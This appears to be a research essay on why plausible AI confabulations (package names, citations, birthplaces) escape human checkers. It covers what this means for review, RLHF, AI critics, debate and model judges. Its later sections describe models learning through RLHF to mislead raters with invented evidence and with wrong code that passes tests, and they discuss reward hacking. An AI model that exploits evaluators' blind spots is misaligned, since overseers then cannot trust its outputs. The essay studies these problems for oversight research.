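The models tested on package names did better than the other group of models did on references. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names. So some models can recognise invented names that they would produce when writing code.

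Passing the work to a related model helped much less. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write code and gave the prompts it repeatedly failed to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed on 71 of 85 (84%). These were the hardest prompts, many of which the researchers had designed to provoke invented names, and the larger model did not necessarily invent the same name.

### What a lookup can settle

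Looking up references catches fabrications that reading misses. Several expert reviewers had overlooked each of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references, which software found by searching for the cited works. A reader judges whether a reference looks real, and a good fabrication does. A search doesn't depend on how probable the reference seems, but it has to match the title, authors and identifier together, as chimeric references show.

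The method works only while every item in the catalogue is real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, which are listed only because other papers cite them. Sakai and colleagues traced one invented reference in an ACL paper to such an entry, so the paper's author could have searched for the reference and found what looked like confirmation.

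Package registries have a similar weakness. About 1% of the names in Churilov's study were registered as real packages within six months, so a search would then find them. In Raj and Sahu's tests, half of the 179 package recommendations that their system flagged were already on PyPI, often with names similar to those of better-known projects. Checking only whether a package exists would not have caught any of those.

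A cited paper may also exist but not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented titles, and say reliable methods for detecting it are still being developed. To check, someone has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

For many other claims, no suitable catalogue exists. A missing record is good evidence of invention only if the catalogue is nearly complete, as a package registry is. If a basketball database has no entry for an obscure player, that isn't evidence about whether the player came from Chicago. Most statements in a policy memo or a patient's notes aren't indexed anywhere. Nobody can look up why a committee rejected a proposal if its members left no record, or what a patient said if no one wrote it down.

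## Whether likely errors are harder to catch than random ones

When readers can't settle a claim by checking a catalogue, catching an error depends on whether they doubt it. If the four-step argument is right, they doubt likely errors less often than random ones. To test this directly, researchers could make two false versions of one AI answer, identical except that one contains a likely wrong name and the other a random one, and compare how often people flag each.

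A limited search of preprints found no experiment comparing how well people catch likely errors and random ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI, and its summary table lists none that varied how likely the wrong answer was. Researchers often make every planted error plausible because they want realistic material. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted one error in each of three tasks. All three errors fit the context, and the study did not compare types of error.

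### Subtle and glaring fabrications

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a correct one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a glaring fabrication. For one question, the correct answer was "white", the subtle fabrication was a "pale violet hue" and the glaring one was a brilliant neon green. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale, and saw only one version of any question. About half saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The table shows the share of fabrications that people rated as inaccurate.

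| | Subtle fabrications | Glaring fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 25% | 48% |
| Warning | 32% | 57% |

Someone clicking at random would have caught 40%. Each person judged both kinds in one mixed list, so the gap reflects sensitivity. In d′, the gap is about 0.63 without the warning and 0.66 with it. The warning did not lower people's average rating of the correct answers, so it seems to have done more than make people suspicious of everything.

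But the experiment varied the size of the falsehood, not its likelihood. Pale violet is closer to white than neon green is, yet few people would guess either. The glaring versions also contained more invented text and more alarming phrases, such as a reference to a secret kept by space agencies. The result supports step three, that people notice a clash with what they expect, although the experiment did not compare likely errors with random ones. Oliveira and colleagues likewise conclude that raters recognised errors less well as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent, but they did not separate the effects of plausibility and fluency.

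### When every answer is equally probable

The argument applies least to birthdays and page numbers, where no answer is much more probable than another. Information theory measures an answer's surprise in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. In the invented prior for players' birthplaces, Chicago has a probability of 8% and so 3.6 bits of surprise, while a city with a probability of 1% has 6.6. Readers notice an answer that is more surprising than is usual for its kind. A birthday of 17 March has 8.5 bits, more than either city, but nobody doubts it because every other date is just as surprising.

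Errors are no easier to catch when all possible answers are about equally likely. A reader who doesn't know someone's birthday, for example, has no reason to doubt any date, so a random date passes as easily as a likely answer like "Chicago" does. Random errors are easy to notice only where most possible answers would look odd.

Readers can still catch such errors in other ways. Repeating the question may produce a different date. Someone who knows that models often get dates wrong can also check every date, however ordinary it looks. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish this scepticism about a type of content, such as citations or exact figures, from scepticism prompted by something odd in the answer. None of the studies they review compared types of content, so how often people are sceptical of a whole type is unknown.

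### Mistakes no person would make

The argument also assumes that answers a model ranks as probable will seem probable to the person checking them. In their IEEE Spectrum essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors differ from human ones mainly in being weird. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, where they will often admit ignorance. According to the essay, a language model's errors are spread almost evenly across topics, and it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. It might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If most errors were that absurd, readers would catch them easily.

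The claim about confidence is out of date, since some current models decline most of the questions they cannot answer. The claim about topics has some support. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82% of them, while people solved 67%, and how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail. Newer models failed on many of the same questions as people (a correlation of 0.41), although the researchers had chosen questions that were hard for both.

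Readers may miss errors that turn up in unexpected places. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems. Participants put it at about 90% for the problems that people find easiest and 65% for the hardest, although its real success rate hardly changed with difficulty. People who check where they expect errors would therefore check the answers to hard problems and trust the answers to easy ones too much.

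A model can get a surprising question wrong by giving an unsurprising answer. Schneier and Sanders concede that models tend to repeat common words from their training data, and may guess a familiar place name like "America" when the question concerns somewhere more exotic. They compare this to people's habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. This is the same behaviour as in step one of the argument, and a reader who shares the habit would accept the answer.

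Their essay is more persuasive about tasks in which people have experience that models lack, such as judging which household tasks are unsafe. The priors of models and readers probably agree more on some subjects than on others, and nobody has measured that agreement for wrong answers to ordinary factual questions.

### The errors that people get to see

Schneier and Sanders mention chatbots that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. Such errors became famous because anyone can see they are wrong. Errors found in published work are biased the other way, because reviewers have already removed some of the obvious ones. Neither collection is a good guide to the errors models usually make.

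Suppose that four in five of the errors found in published reports are likely ones. Two quite different histories could explain this:

| | Share of the model's errors that are likely | Likely errors caught | Unlikely errors caught | Share of remaining errors that are likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours likely errors | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Readers miss likely errors | 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

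We cannot tell from the published errors alone which of these histories is correct, so those errors are weak evidence for step one. The best evidence for that step avoids this problem because researchers collected every wrong answer a model gave to a fixed list of questions, before readers had rejected any.

However, this point does not count against the argument's conclusion, because checking makes the remaining errors look more plausible only if readers remove implausible errors more often than plausible ones, as the argument predicts.

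### Experts who know the usual mistake

A likely error could be easier to catch than a random one if the reader knows it is a common mistake. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a geography teacher may spot "Sydney" as an error faster than the name of a small town in Queensland.

Catching a likely error requires knowledge of the particular question. A teacher who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra would probably reject a wrong answer, whether it was likely or random. But no expert knows the common mistakes about where obscure basketball players were born.

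An expert on the model, though, could know that it tends to answer "Chicago". Suppose that 8 of 100 players come from Chicago, and that the model has learned 90 of the 100 birthplaces and answers "Chicago" for the other ten. It will answer "Chicago" about 17 times, and about nine of those answers will be wrong. All its other answers will be right. A checker who knows this should look up only the "Chicago" answers, whereas a reader guided by surprise would look up the less expected cities.

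The advantage disappears if the model draws its guesses from the prior instead of giving its top answer. About 9% of its "Chicago" answers would then be wrong, as would 10% of its answers naming rare cities. Knowing a model's habits helps most when its errors repeat. For example, programmers could block the 104 package names that five models all invented, but not a name that a model invents once.

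Some evidence suggests that people catch more errors when they know where an AI system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of these weak points improved error detection in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues also cite evidence that experts in a field struggle to identify the weak points unaided. Most readers therefore probably judge an answer by how well it fits the subject, not by what the model tends to get wrong.

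### Likely errors that are nearly right

A likely error might matter less than a random one if it is closer to the truth. This is often so for numbers. Suppose that hospitals of a certain kind have 400 beds on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the numbers follow a bell curve. A model that lacks the figure for one hospital could guess in several ways:

| How the model picks the number | Average distance from the truth |
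|---|---|
| Always the typical figure, 400 | 80 beds |
| A draw from the bell curve | 113 beds |
| An even draw between 0 and 2,000 | 685 beds |

The expected harm from an error is the chance that nobody catches it multiplied by the harm it then does. As a rough illustration, if the catch rates that Nahar and colleagues found without a warning, 25% and 48%, applied to likely and random errors respectively, people would miss 75% of the likely errors and 52% of the random ones. Likely errors would then do less harm overall if each uncaught one did less than 69% as much damage as an uncaught random one. If damage grows in proportion to distance, the typical figure does 12% as much damage as the even draw, so the objection succeeds for this kind of number.

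Likely errors can still be dangerous where people depend on the exceptions. If a patient with failing kidneys needs a tenth of the usual dose of a drug, the likely error is to give the usual dose, which could harm the patient. A dose of 4,000 tablets would be a larger error, but no pharmacist would dispense it.

When the answer is a name, how far a wrong answer is from the truth rarely matters. If the player comes from a village in Texas, someone who needs the birth certificate is helped no more by "Chicago" than by a village in Nebraska. When a likely error and a random one do equal damage, the catch rates above imply that likely errors do about 45% more harm in total. A likely name also belongs to a real person more often, as when an invented reference credits a prolific researcher with a paper they never wrote.

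### Whether an absurd error puts people on guard

An absurd error might also make a reader check everything else more carefully. If so, readers get no such warning from a model that makes only likely errors, and the problem is worse than the argument implies.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people react more strongly to strange errors. They showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with a parenting chatbot. The first three answers were useful, and the last two were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might discuss where in the car to install one (a humanlike misunderstanding) or recommend a brand of baby food (a strange one). Different parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

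People's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the stranger errors, and their trust fell 75% further. Of the people who saw those errors, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. They had become less willing to use the chatbot, but that doesn't mean they checked its answers more carefully.

The effect on behaviour was too small to detect in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.

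The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Bids fell more clearly with the number of errors, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, bids were also lower after five errors on easy diagrams among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Familiarity with AI may therefore make odd failures less shocking.

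Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, reports a similar balance. In the first of three experiments, 33 people rated a simulated system that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. They gave it 95 out of 100 when it found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Whether the system missed anyone therefore affected ratings more than how obvious the miss was, and danger mattered more than either. Among the people who were hard to see, missing someone on the track close to the train brought the rating down to 36, while missing someone far away and off the track left it at 82. Participants had been told that the system could not judge danger.

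The errors in all three studies were pointed out or in plain view, so the studies measure how people react to an error they have seen. A likely error may go unnoticed and so give no warning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who missed a planted flaw in a model's reasoning trusted it about as much as people who saw sound reasoning, while those who spotted the flaw trusted it much less.

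In the signal detection example, a checker who misses the first error in a report could also miss more of the later ones. Suppose noticing any error makes the checker lower the criterion from 1.5 to 0.5, which raises the catch rate for likely errors from 16% to 50%. If the first error is an unlikely one, the checker has a 69% chance of noticing it and, averaged over both outcomes, catches 39% of the likely errors that follow. That average falls to 21% if the first error is a likely one, because the checker has only a 16% chance of noticing it. No experiment has yet tested whether noticing one strange error improves detection of the next ordinary one.

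### What the checker knows

These objections suggest that the effect of likelihood depends on what the checker knows. The table gives rough predictions for an attentive checker who looks nothing up, wrongly flags about 10% of true claims, and is answering questions for which some answers are more likely than others beforehand. "Likely" here means likely to the checker.

| | Likely error | Random error |
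|---|---|---|
| Checker knows the right answer | 50–70% caught | 70–90% caught |
| Checker does not know it | 5–10% caught | 25–50% caught |

The top row is based on the trick-question experiments, in which people usually knew the answer but missed Moses far more often than Nixon. Its predictions are somewhat higher than most of those results because readers notice an error more easily when it is the main point of a sentence. The top-left prediction would be too low for notorious mistakes such as "Sydney".

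The bottom row is more speculative. A reader who doesn't know the birthplace has no reason to doubt "Chicago" and should flag it no more often than a true answer. A tiny village may raise doubt, but so will some true birthplaces. Nahar and colleagues' participants caught about half of the glaring fabrications, and an ordinary sentence naming a village is less startling than those. With a flat prior, both figures in this row would fall to about the false alarm rate.

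*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) is consistent with the table but tests little of it. Students' accounts suggest that they catch obvious errors in familiar subjects and miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects. These two cases, the top right and bottom left of the table, differ in both the students' knowledge and the likelihood of the wrong answer, so either could explain the result. Students also cannot report errors they never noticed.

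### An experiment that would settle the question

Two existing datasets could give a first indication. In one, Marcoccia and colleagues randomly chose which of three wrong answers to each film question a participant saw. If new participants rated how likely those 18 answers seem, researchers could check whether the original participants followed the likelier ones more often. However, all 18 came from a model's attempts to answer the questions, so few may be as odd as a random error.

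In a preliminary test for Jones and colleagues' 30 questions, the share of students who chose the wrong option ranged from 12% to 81%. The data are public, so an analysis could show whether the adviser defended popular wrong options more successfully than less popular ones. But the questions also differed in subject and difficulty, so the analysis could not isolate the effect of likelihood.

A new experiment could do so in five steps.

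1. Choose questions with uneven priors, such as players' birthplaces. Mozafari and Piryani (2025), in *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, offer 10,000 questions with 100,000 candidate answers, each with a plausibility score. People similar to the checkers should rate the answers again, because the prediction concerns the checker's prior.
2. Write one short answer to each question and make three versions: the right name, a likely wrong name and a wrong name drawn evenly from a list of the right type. The answers should give no reasons, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) shows that model-written reasons change how plausible people find an answer.
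3. Include some names that separate likelihood from familiarity. Paris is a familiar name but an unlikely birthplace for an American player. Kaunas is less familiar to most Americans but likely for a player with a Lithuanian surname.
4. Give each person one long list of mostly true answers, with both kinds of error mixed in, and vary which version of a question each person sees.
5. Record whether people flag an answer, whether they look it up and whether they finally accept it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most studies measure only the last of these. Only after the list should the researchers ask which answers people already knew, because asking sooner could make them more careful.

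The true answers must also include both likely and unlikely names. Otherwise a reader who flags every unfamiliar town would seem to be good at finding random errors. If that reader flags unfamiliar towns just as often when they are correct, the higher catch rate shows only a distrust of unfamiliar towns.

The researchers would need about 330 judgements of each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 25% and 35%. They would need somewhat more because each person would make several judgements, but a few hundred participants would be enough. If people who didn't know the answers caught both kinds equally often, step three would fail for AI output, regardless of the results for the Moses illusion. If they missed more of the likely errors only when the names were also familiar, familiarity would explain the result better than likelihood.

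## Consequences for training and oversight by humans

Editors remove what reviewers flag, companies compare models by how raters score them, and developers train models to produce more of what raters approve. If reviewers and raters miss errors that resemble likely answers more often than they miss other errors, all three practices favour errors of that kind.

### What a review leaves behind

In the earlier signal detection example, a checker caught 16% of likely errors and 69% of unlikely ones. Suppose a set of reports contains 50 errors of each kind, and several reviewers with those catch rates read the reports in turn, removing the errors they notice.

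| | Likely errors left | Unlikely errors left | Total left | Share that are likely | Share of errors this review caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | |
| After one review | 42 | 15.5 | 57.5 | 73% | 43% |
| After two | 35.3 | 4.8 | 40.1 | 88% | 30% |
| After three | 29.6 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 95% | 22% |

Each review leaves fewer errors. But the third reviewer, though as skilled as the first, catches only about half as large a share of the errors still present, because most of them are the kind reviewers miss. An editor who sees the number of flags fall may conclude that the reports are nearly clean when 31 errors remain.

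The catch rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors of the same kind are equally easy to catch and that nobody adds new ones. Each review multiplies the ratio of likely to unlikely errors by 0.84/0.31, or about 2.7, whatever the starting ratio.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewers miss errors independently, because people who share expectations will overlook the same things. If the reviewers' misses within each kind of error had a correlation of 0.5, 49 errors would survive two reviews, and 79% of those would resemble likely answers. If the second reviewer missed exactly what the first had missed, the second review would catch no additional errors.

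Different catch rates can also mislead a company deciding which of two models to release. Suppose 10% of the first model's claims are false, all of them unlikely errors, and 30% of the second's are false, all of them likely errors. Raters who also flag 7% of true claims will flag about 13% of the first model's claims and 10% of the second's, so the second model will look better even though it is wrong three times as often.

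### Rewarding answers that pass

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers. What the model learns therefore depends on which answers raters accept.

Suppose a model has not learned where an obscure player was born and earns 1 point whenever a rater accepts its answer. Under the earlier prior, "Chicago" has an 8% chance of being right and a rare city 1%. If raters have the catch rates above and wrongly reject 7% of true answers, they will accept "Chicago" 85% of the time and the rare city 32% of the time. A grader with an answer key would accept them 8% and 1% of the time. "Chicago" therefore has an advantage of 53 percentage points with these raters, but only 7 percentage points when the grader has an answer key.

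Rewarding abstention does not solve this, because a penalty for wrong answers works only when someone notices the error. If a rejected answer costs 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0, "Chicago" earns an average of −2.68 points from the grader with the key but +0.39 from the raters. The rare city earns −1.74 from the raters. Training on the raters' verdicts would therefore teach the model to abstain only when its best guess looks unlikely. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because errors the raters miss earn a higher reward.

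### An experiment on misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea with human raters. It used two open models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

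The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people rejected, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% | +6 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% | +9 points |
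| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% | +14 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong ones. People did not put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests.

The programming task comes closest to training on a checker's blind spots. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, although those tests were not used in training. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. On the question-answering task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence,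 including statistics, and contradicted itself less often.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the conclusion in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model received no passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. When they ran the original code themselves, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

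They then repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not fix this and retest. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters cannot read everything.

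The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But in the experiment, the model had not seen the passage and the reward model could not check it. Confabulations occur under similar conditions, so the experiment still shows what can happen when neither model has the fact. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and nobody has measured how often people would catch the 28% of answers that their corrected model got wrong. The experiment also dealt with persuasive arguments and programs, and did not test whether RLHF makes a model choose more probable names.

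### Whether raters prefer typical text

Raters may reward typical answers even without mistaking them for true ones. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful than its pair if a base model gave it a higher probability per token, and this held with two different base models.

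To show what this preference does in training, they write the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

where α measures the preference for typical text. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally useful, the best policy under this reward raises each answer's original probability to the power

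γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Any positive α therefore concentrates output on answers that were already likely. If α equals β, γ is 2 and each probability is squared. This is the sharpened prior in the earlier table of ways to answer, which raises the share of "Chicago" answers from 8% to 28%. The same should happen if raters cannot tell which birthplace is right, because the reward then treats all the answers as equally useful.

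The evidence is stronger for wording than for facts. An answer's average probability per token depends mostly on its style, and a single city name barely affects it. Equal correctness ratings also don't guarantee that two answers are equally true. But in a short-answer example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked directly to name a US state kept giving California and Texas. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A checker could use the same kind of prompt to find out that "Chicago" was one weak guess among many.

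Model judges may also prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which such judges scored predictable text higher than people did. Their own experiment followed two families of small open models through post-training, using each version both to write short stories and to judge pairs of them. The stories became 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% less in the other. By their best estimates, post-training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, and an increase of more than about five points is unlikely. It did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the pair. Post-training can therefore make a model's writing more predictable without making the same model favor predictable text more when it judges, at least in small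 models judging fiction.

### Why systematic mistakes do more damage

Checkers also make random mistakes, for example when they lose concentration, but these usually do less harm in training than a consistent blind spot. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 60% of players, and 8% of players were born in Chicago, both among those whose birthplace the model knows and among the rest. One checker looks up every answer but records the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. Another accepts "Chicago" for every player and judges all other answers correctly. The table gives the share of answers each would reward.

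| How the model answers | Correct | Rewarded by the checker with random mistakes | Rewarded by the checker who accepts every "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls what it can, draws from the prior otherwise | 61% | 57% | 64% |
| Recalls what it can, says "Chicago" otherwise | 63% | 58% | 100% |
| Says "Chicago" every time | 8% | 25% | 100% |

When graders make mistakes at random, a right answer earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.6, which slows learning, but more accurate ways of answering still earn more. The mistakes average out over thousands of verdicts because they affect all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike.

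The second checker is far more accurate at first, misjudging only about 3% of answers while the model draws its guesses from the prior. But a model that always answers "Chicago" gets the same reward as one that recalls the facts it knows, so the reward does nothing to preserve recall. If the model drifts into always answering "Chicago", this checker will misjudge about 92% of answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this difference when they trained small models on sums with decimals and introduced mistakes into an automatic checker. Moderate random mistakes and the rejection of correct answers written in a particular format delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Accepting wrong answers that were close to the correct one had a lasting effect. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy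 stopped improving. Of their tests, this one most resembles a person accepting plausible errors.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the effect of accepting any answer containing a chosen word depended on the word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate checker. It was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", which a model can add to a correct solution, and 0.6% when the word was "python", which led the model to write imitation code with made-up results.

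Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's mistakes matters more than their rate. For random mistakes, the strength of the training signal is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

which is 0.6 for the first checker in the example. In one experiment, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Another model collapsed when training reversed 30%, so tolerance varies. *Rate or Fate?* also models random mistakes with these two rates, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that supervision generated by AI can introduce systematic bias instead.

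Random mistakes can be worse than systematic ones when they leave no signal at all. Egashira and colleagues cite an experiment in which a completely random answer key destroyed learning, while a key made of a model's wrong answers only reduced the gains. Some of those "wrong" answers were probably right, since Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the answers in one such key were correct. Most of this research uses automatic checkers and problems with definite solutions, so it supports the general point about systematic mistakes but doesn't measure how much damage human raters do.

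### What AI critics can add

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. Many of these methods use more AI. An AI helper can catch a false "Chicago" only if it has the missing fact, access to a source, or a prior that gives Chicago a lower probability than the rater's does.

An AI critic points out faults in an answer for a person to consider. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, offer indirect evidence of what critics can find. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for example by replacing the name of one programming library with that of a related one. Models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

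Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43%. With feedback, Gemini fixed 96% and Qwen fixed 78%. A capable critic could therefore find many errors that people might overlook, although Gemini had the advantage of having written the errors itself.

But a planted error replaces something that a model may well know, whereas a model confabulates when it lacks the knowledge. A critic built on the same model has the same gap and the same prior, so it has little basis for flagging "Chicago" as wrong. It is more useful for catching contradictions and reasoning mistakes, which it can find in the answer itself. A critic's comments are also a form of AI assistance, which made people less likely to correct model errors in the experiments described earlier.

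### What debate can add

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. One debater has to argue against "Chicago" even if both models rate it as the most probable answer, so the judge hears an objection the models might not have raised unprompted. The objection is valuable if the debater can support it, for example with a quotation the judge can verify.

If neither debater knows the fact, their arguments still rest on the same prior. Suppose one argues for Chicago and the other for a rare city. Without solid evidence for either, a judge will probably choose Chicago, which is eight times as likely under the earlier prior. But there is only a 9% chance that either city is right. Unless the judge can reject both, the debate will usually end with a false answer that has survived a challenge.

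In 2024 Wen and colleagues noted that most research on critics, debate and similar methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A fair test would include questions that none of the models can answer correctly.

### What model judges can add

A model judge replaces or supplements the human rater. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy would produce:

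similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 70% of the time and independent models of the same accuracy would agree 50% of the time, their similarity is 0.4.

Nine judge models graded the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

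Using a different company's model does not guarantee a different prior. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Those models are now old, but the newer results on correlated errors described earlier are consistent with this finding.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models are worse at judging answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers in which only one had repaired the planted error. It chose the repaired answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix that error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. The second figure is still much better than chance, so a model can be of some use in judging corrections it could not make alone, but it is less reliable on these errors, where outside help would matter most.

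A supervisor that differs from the model it trains can be useful even if it is less capable. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two initially differed more. Part of the gain came from the weaker model's knowledge. This supports choosing supervisors for knowledge the model lacks as well as for overall accuracy.

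People are one such source, because their errors overlap less with a model's than another model's do, but it is hard to know when to believe them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, and combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The potential gain was larger in Shi and colleagues' data, where a perfect rule for choosing between the committees and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. But across 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, even the best rule in each case averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

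By contrast, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, improved fact-checking by using the AI's confidence to decide whether to use its rating or a person's. This rule should work when the AI has low confidence in its wrong answers, but it will not send a confidently wrong "Chicago" to a person.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can find out what its checkers miss by planting errors. The test set should contain likely errors, random errors and true claims, so that it gives a catch rate for each kind of error and a false alarm rate.

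Planting both likely and unlikely errors makes a large difference to the estimate of how many errors remain. In the review example, the first reviewer finds about 43 of the 100 errors. If the organisation had planted only unlikely errors, it would have measured a catch rate of 69%, estimated a total of about 62 errors (43 ÷ 0.69) and concluded that 19 remained. About 58 actually remain. Using a separate catch rate for each kind gives the right answer, because finding 8 likely errors at a rate of 16% implies that there were 50.

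A test with 50 planted errors of each kind can show a gap between measured catch rates of 16% and 69%. The uncertainty ranges would be about 8% to 29% for the lower rate and about 55% to 80% for the higher one, which do not overlap.

Someone has to confirm that the planted errors are in fact errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of theirs by hand and found that 92% of the changes to technical answers had made the answer wrong, but only 59% of the changes to creative writing had. Planting many errors can also inflate the results, because people catch a larger share when errors are common. The organisation must also keep a list of the planted errors so that none ends up in the released version.

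### Judging before seeing the answer

Checkers can write down their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before they see the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest this to keep people from abandoning corrections, but did not test it. In the film experiments described earlier, people without AI gave three times as many correct answers as people who could see the model's false ones, so false AI answers can displace many correct ones.

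Writing an answer down does not stop people from changing their minds. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first, and many still gave up answers they had been confident about when an adviser that had always been wrong disagreed. The record is useful mainly because someone else can use it to find the cases where the first answer differs from the AI's.

Having checkers write their own answer and compare it with the model's helps least with facts they don't know. A checker who has to guess an obscure player's birthplace may write "Chicago", as the model did, and the match then looks like confirmation although both answers came from similar priors. Recording the checker's confidence reduces this problem, because an organisation can then ignore matches where the checker was guessing.

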